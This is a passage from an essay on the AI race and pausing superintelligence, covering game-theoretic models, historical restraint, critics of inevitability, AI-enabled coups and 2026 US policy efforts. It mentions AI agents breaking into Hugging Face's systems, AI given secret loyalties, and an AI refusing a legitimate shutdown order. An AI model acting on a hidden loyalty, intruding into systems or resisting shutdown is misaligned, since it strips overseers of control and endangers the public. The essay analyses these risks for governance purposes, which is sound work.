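Suppose *w* is 4, because a lone racer wins and stays in charge. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. The two firms that stopped checking tax returns had the same problem.

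Now suppose *w* is only 2, because a lone racer would probably lose control of its AI. A joint pause is now stable, because a country that left it would get 2 instead of 3. But a joint race is also stable, because a country that paused alone would get 0 instead of 1. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Pausing is better if *q* is more than one half.

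A country can calculate *w* from its own estimate of the danger. If success is worth 4 and losing control is worth 0, then *w* is 4 times the chance of keeping control, and a joint pause becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 25 percent. Christiano's estimate of roughly 50 percent, for development at full speed, would make *w* about 2. If losing control is instead worth −4, as bad as success is good, the pause becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 12.5 percent.

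However, both countries have to see the danger. If A puts the chance of losing control at 50 percent and B puts it at 10 percent, then *w* is 3.6 for B, and B will race whatever A does. A can foresee this and will race too, despite its fears.

Verification can make a pause stable even when *w* is 4. Suppose a country that cheats on a joint pause is caught early with probability *d*, after which both countries race and get 1 each. The cheater can then expect 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 if *d* is more than one third. If *w* is 2, verification reduces the trust that a pause requires. A needs to be only (1 − *d*)/2 confident that B will pause, so a 50 percent chance of catching cheats early would lower the required confidence from 50 percent to 25 percent. Both results depend on early detection, because discovering a secret project after it had succeeded would not help the other country.

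Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every leading AI company should give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares it to placing government supervisors inside banks. It could work well among American companies. Between the United States and China, inspectors would probably have to rely more on finding and monitoring chips, as in Plan A, because neither government would readily let the other's experts work in its laboratories.

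The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. A lead makes it easier to pause, since a country nine months ahead can wait six months and still be ahead. But the country that is behind may see the restrictions as the real purpose of the plan. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

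### Technologies that people held back

If the game is a good guide, restraint should be easiest where racing alone brings little advantage. History mostly fits this.

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many people expected cloned babies to follow. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, which are much closer to humans, yet there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. The restraint has lasted even though the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding and the United States has no federal ban. But cloned babies would give a country no military advantage and little money. The restraint also did not need to be perfect, because one secret clone would have harmed few people, whereas one misaligned superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.

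Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a disease can spread back to the country that releases it, just as an AI might escape its builders. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and most countries have since joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, giving up a weapon they did not expect to control. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The cheating lasted almost twenty years, and Russia admitted it only in 1992. AI is harder to give up than biological weapons because it earns its makers a great deal of money.

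Amodei's idea of pacing resembles what biologists did in the 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. The work resumed under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. The pause succeeded partly because the field was small and had few commercial investors, so prominent scientists could persuade most of the others.

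Restraint failed with the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the United States not to develop it. President Truman went ahead, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first, and by 1955 both countries had tested such a bomb. An earlier ban also failed. In 1899 governments at a conference in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. During the First World War, when aircraft had made bombing practical, both sides bombed cities.

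Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Treaties, inspections and the difficulty of enriching uranium all helped. Advanced chips are also hard to make, but a trained AI, unlike a bomb, could be stolen by copying it. The hydrogen bomb is the most worrying precedent, since fear of a rival drove that race too. But the builders of a superintelligence may not be able to expect to keep control of it, as the hydrogen bomb's builders could.

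### Inevitability as a political story

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O’Sullivan argues that AI companies manufacture this impression. He thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them. Since the mid-20th century, researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He considers such forecasts useful because the date is near enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to put off accountability.

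O'Sullivan also thinks that word choice makes superintelligence seem inevitable. For example, people who call alignment the central problem assume that superhuman AI will exist. Trump went further in September 2026, when he ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, IANS reports. O'Sullivan would rather people argued about systems already in use, such as those that direct warehouse workers. He suggests giving citizens' assemblies real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition. Their members would not need to understand the software, just as voters can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

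O'Sullivan explains well who benefits from belief in inevitability, but the belief could still be true. A drug company profits from warnings about a disease, and the disease may still be dangerous. His description of superintelligence as merely theoretical also already looks dated. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

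The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a related complaint about the "machine god" metaphor on his blog, Programmable Mutter. Once people believe a god is coming, he says, they ask only whether it will be kind. In his view, Washington's AI debate is between people who fear this god and people who want it to arrive sooner. Farrell and his colleagues prefer to treat AI as a social and cultural technology. He does not want their approach to dominate either, because nobody, including AI's creators, seems to understand AI well or predict it usefully.

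According to Farrell, the most obvious reason to worry about alignment depends on three claims: intelligence greater than ours is possible, high intelligence cannot exist without strong intentions, and current methods will lead to superintelligence. He considers the first very likely and the other two very unlikely, so their combined probability is very low. But the claim about intentions is stricter than necessary. Even if a superintelligence could exist without goals, companies deliberately build AI agents that pursue goals, and one of those could be dangerous.

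In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because inventing a method takes much less time than turning it into useful products and reorganizing institutions around them. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, since their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control very capable systems with audits, monitoring and limits on what the systems may do.

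Their argument about slow adoption has held up better than their predictions about what AI would be able to do. They predicted that AI would not greatly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, an AI clearly outdid professional canvassers, although only small sums were at stake. Slow adoption also protects people only from AI that depends on their adopting it. An AI company can use its models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals and factories to change, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems even though no one there had adopted them.

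Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that people who want AI to run the world have not thought about how the transition would happen. Torres says that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want it and suggests that some might resist violently, though Torres personally supports only debate and persuasion. Torres is probably right that most people would refuse, although nobody has polled the whole world. Their refusal would be a serious obstacle to a handover, which the leaders of the AI companies also say they oppose. It would be a smaller obstacle to gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone asking for the public's consent.

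### Rule by the people who own the AI

Some sceptics think that if anyone comes to rule through AI, it will be the people who own it. O'Sullivan describes the present arrangement as feudal, with a small corporate elite making the decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, with AI systems that obeyed only one person. A developer might give AI systems a secret loyalty, which could go unnoticed until armies and ministries depended on them. A company might also keep its most capable AI to itself and use it to do the work of a huge number of strategists and hackers.

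After such a coup, the people who had seized power could still overrule their machines, so no AI would be supreme. But those people would dominate everyone else. The objection is therefore a reason to consider rule by AI less likely, but not to consider freedom any safer.

One reply is that the new rulers might not stay in charge. A dictator who had dismissed the human generals would depend on AI for all information, including whether the AI was still loyal. If it was not, the dictator would have no army to call on. Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won the AI race might not remain stable at home. A human coup could therefore be a step toward rule by AI, since it would remove most of the people who might have resisted an AI takeover.

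Some precautions help against both an AI takeover and a coup by people using AI. Outside auditors, for example, can look for secret loyalties as well as misalignment. Other precautions reduce one danger and increase the other. Putting all advanced AI development in a single government project would make a pause easier to enforce, but whoever controlled it would have an excellent opportunity for a coup. An AI that refuses illegal orders could stop a would-be dictator, but it might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down if it wrongly judged the order illegal.

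### Beliefs that help to bring the outcome about

A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money before others do. Similarly, the belief that an AI race is inevitable can help cause one. If *w* is 2 and each country is 60 percent confident that the other will pause, both will pause. If commentators' claims that nobody will ever pause then lower that confidence to 40 percent, both will race, even though the technology and its dangers haven't changed.

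O'Sullivan describes a similar process in the economy. Investors fund work on superintelligence because it seems near, researchers join the companies they think are building the future, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their national champions. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, so the forecast that superintelligence is near looks more accurate than it was.

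People with good intentions can contribute to the race to superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed. Anthropic therefore tried to start a "race to the top" in safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. It is plausible that Anthropic both improves safety at other companies and speeds up the race, and nobody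 has measured which effect is larger.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But whether a pause is feasible depends on what the leading companies, including the one he runs, are expected to do. Each time he rules out a pause, rivals have less reason to risk one.

Denying the danger can also help bring it about. A government that underestimates the chance of losing control may race when a joint pause would have been better for it, spend too little on precautions, and give its rivals a reason to race too. Warnings can reduce the danger if people act on them in time. But a warning that emphasises how powerful superintelligence would be may make governments want it more, unless it also explains that the winner of the race might lose control of it.

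### Efforts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei took up the idea in September. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are capable enough for such research, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

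*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Trump refused to slow development. Instead, on September 29, he and the leaders of several companies signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The accord could make AI development safer, but it does not limit its speed.

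On November 30 Amodei asked for a law, arguing that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
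- Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- Models could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures for these levels.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks if its rivals kept going. OpenAI has also delayed work recently.

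*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on advanced AI put forward by members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, so that they could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Christiano thinks there is a real chance that superintelligence will arrive before then.

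Some lawmakers want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down its system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the law might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

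The White House has resisted several of these efforts. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to follow its rules and start-ups could not. Rules with high fixed costs can have that effect, although Amodei wants his to apply only to frontier companies. The administration has also opposed state action. In February it told a Republican leader in Utah's senate that a fellow Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable". No one on a House committee opposed the bill, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration does accept some controls. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

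Democrats will take over Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) says that some sceptical Republicans might help, but that the effort will probably be difficult.

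Public opinion in the United States favours restraint. An October AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This is weaker evidence of support for slowing AI, because many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills.

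American voters cannot bind China, and the two countries have not yet agreed to slow AI. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.
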